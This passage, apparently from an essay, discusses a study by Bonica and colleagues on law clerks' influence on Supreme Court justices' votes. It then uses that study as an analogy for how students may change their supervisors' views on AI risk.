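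Even replacing a justice's most liberal group of clerks with the most conservative would have raised the conservative share of the justice's votes by only about 2 points, or roughly two votes a year at the 2000s average of about 92 cases a term. But it would have produced 17% more conservative votes in important cases, measured by whether they made the front page of the New York Times, and 12% more in closely divided ones. Bonica and colleagues interpret this as evidence that clerks persuade justices. If justices were simply leaving decisions to their clerks, they would be more likely to do so in minor cases, and the effect should be larger there.

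One weakness is that most of the donations show the clerks' politics after they started work, since very few had donated before. If a justice moved to the right during a term and influenced the clerks to do the same, the clerks' later donations would be more conservative too. Some of the apparent influence of clerks on justices could therefore be the justices' influence on their clerks.

The result still makes it more plausible that students have changed their supervisors' minds about AI. If clerks have the most influence when a justice thinks a case is close, students may have the most influence when a supervisor is unsure, and many researchers are unsure about AI risk. But a justice has to vote by the end of the term, while a professor can put off forming an opinion about AI for years, as Bengio did after Krueger raised the subject with him.
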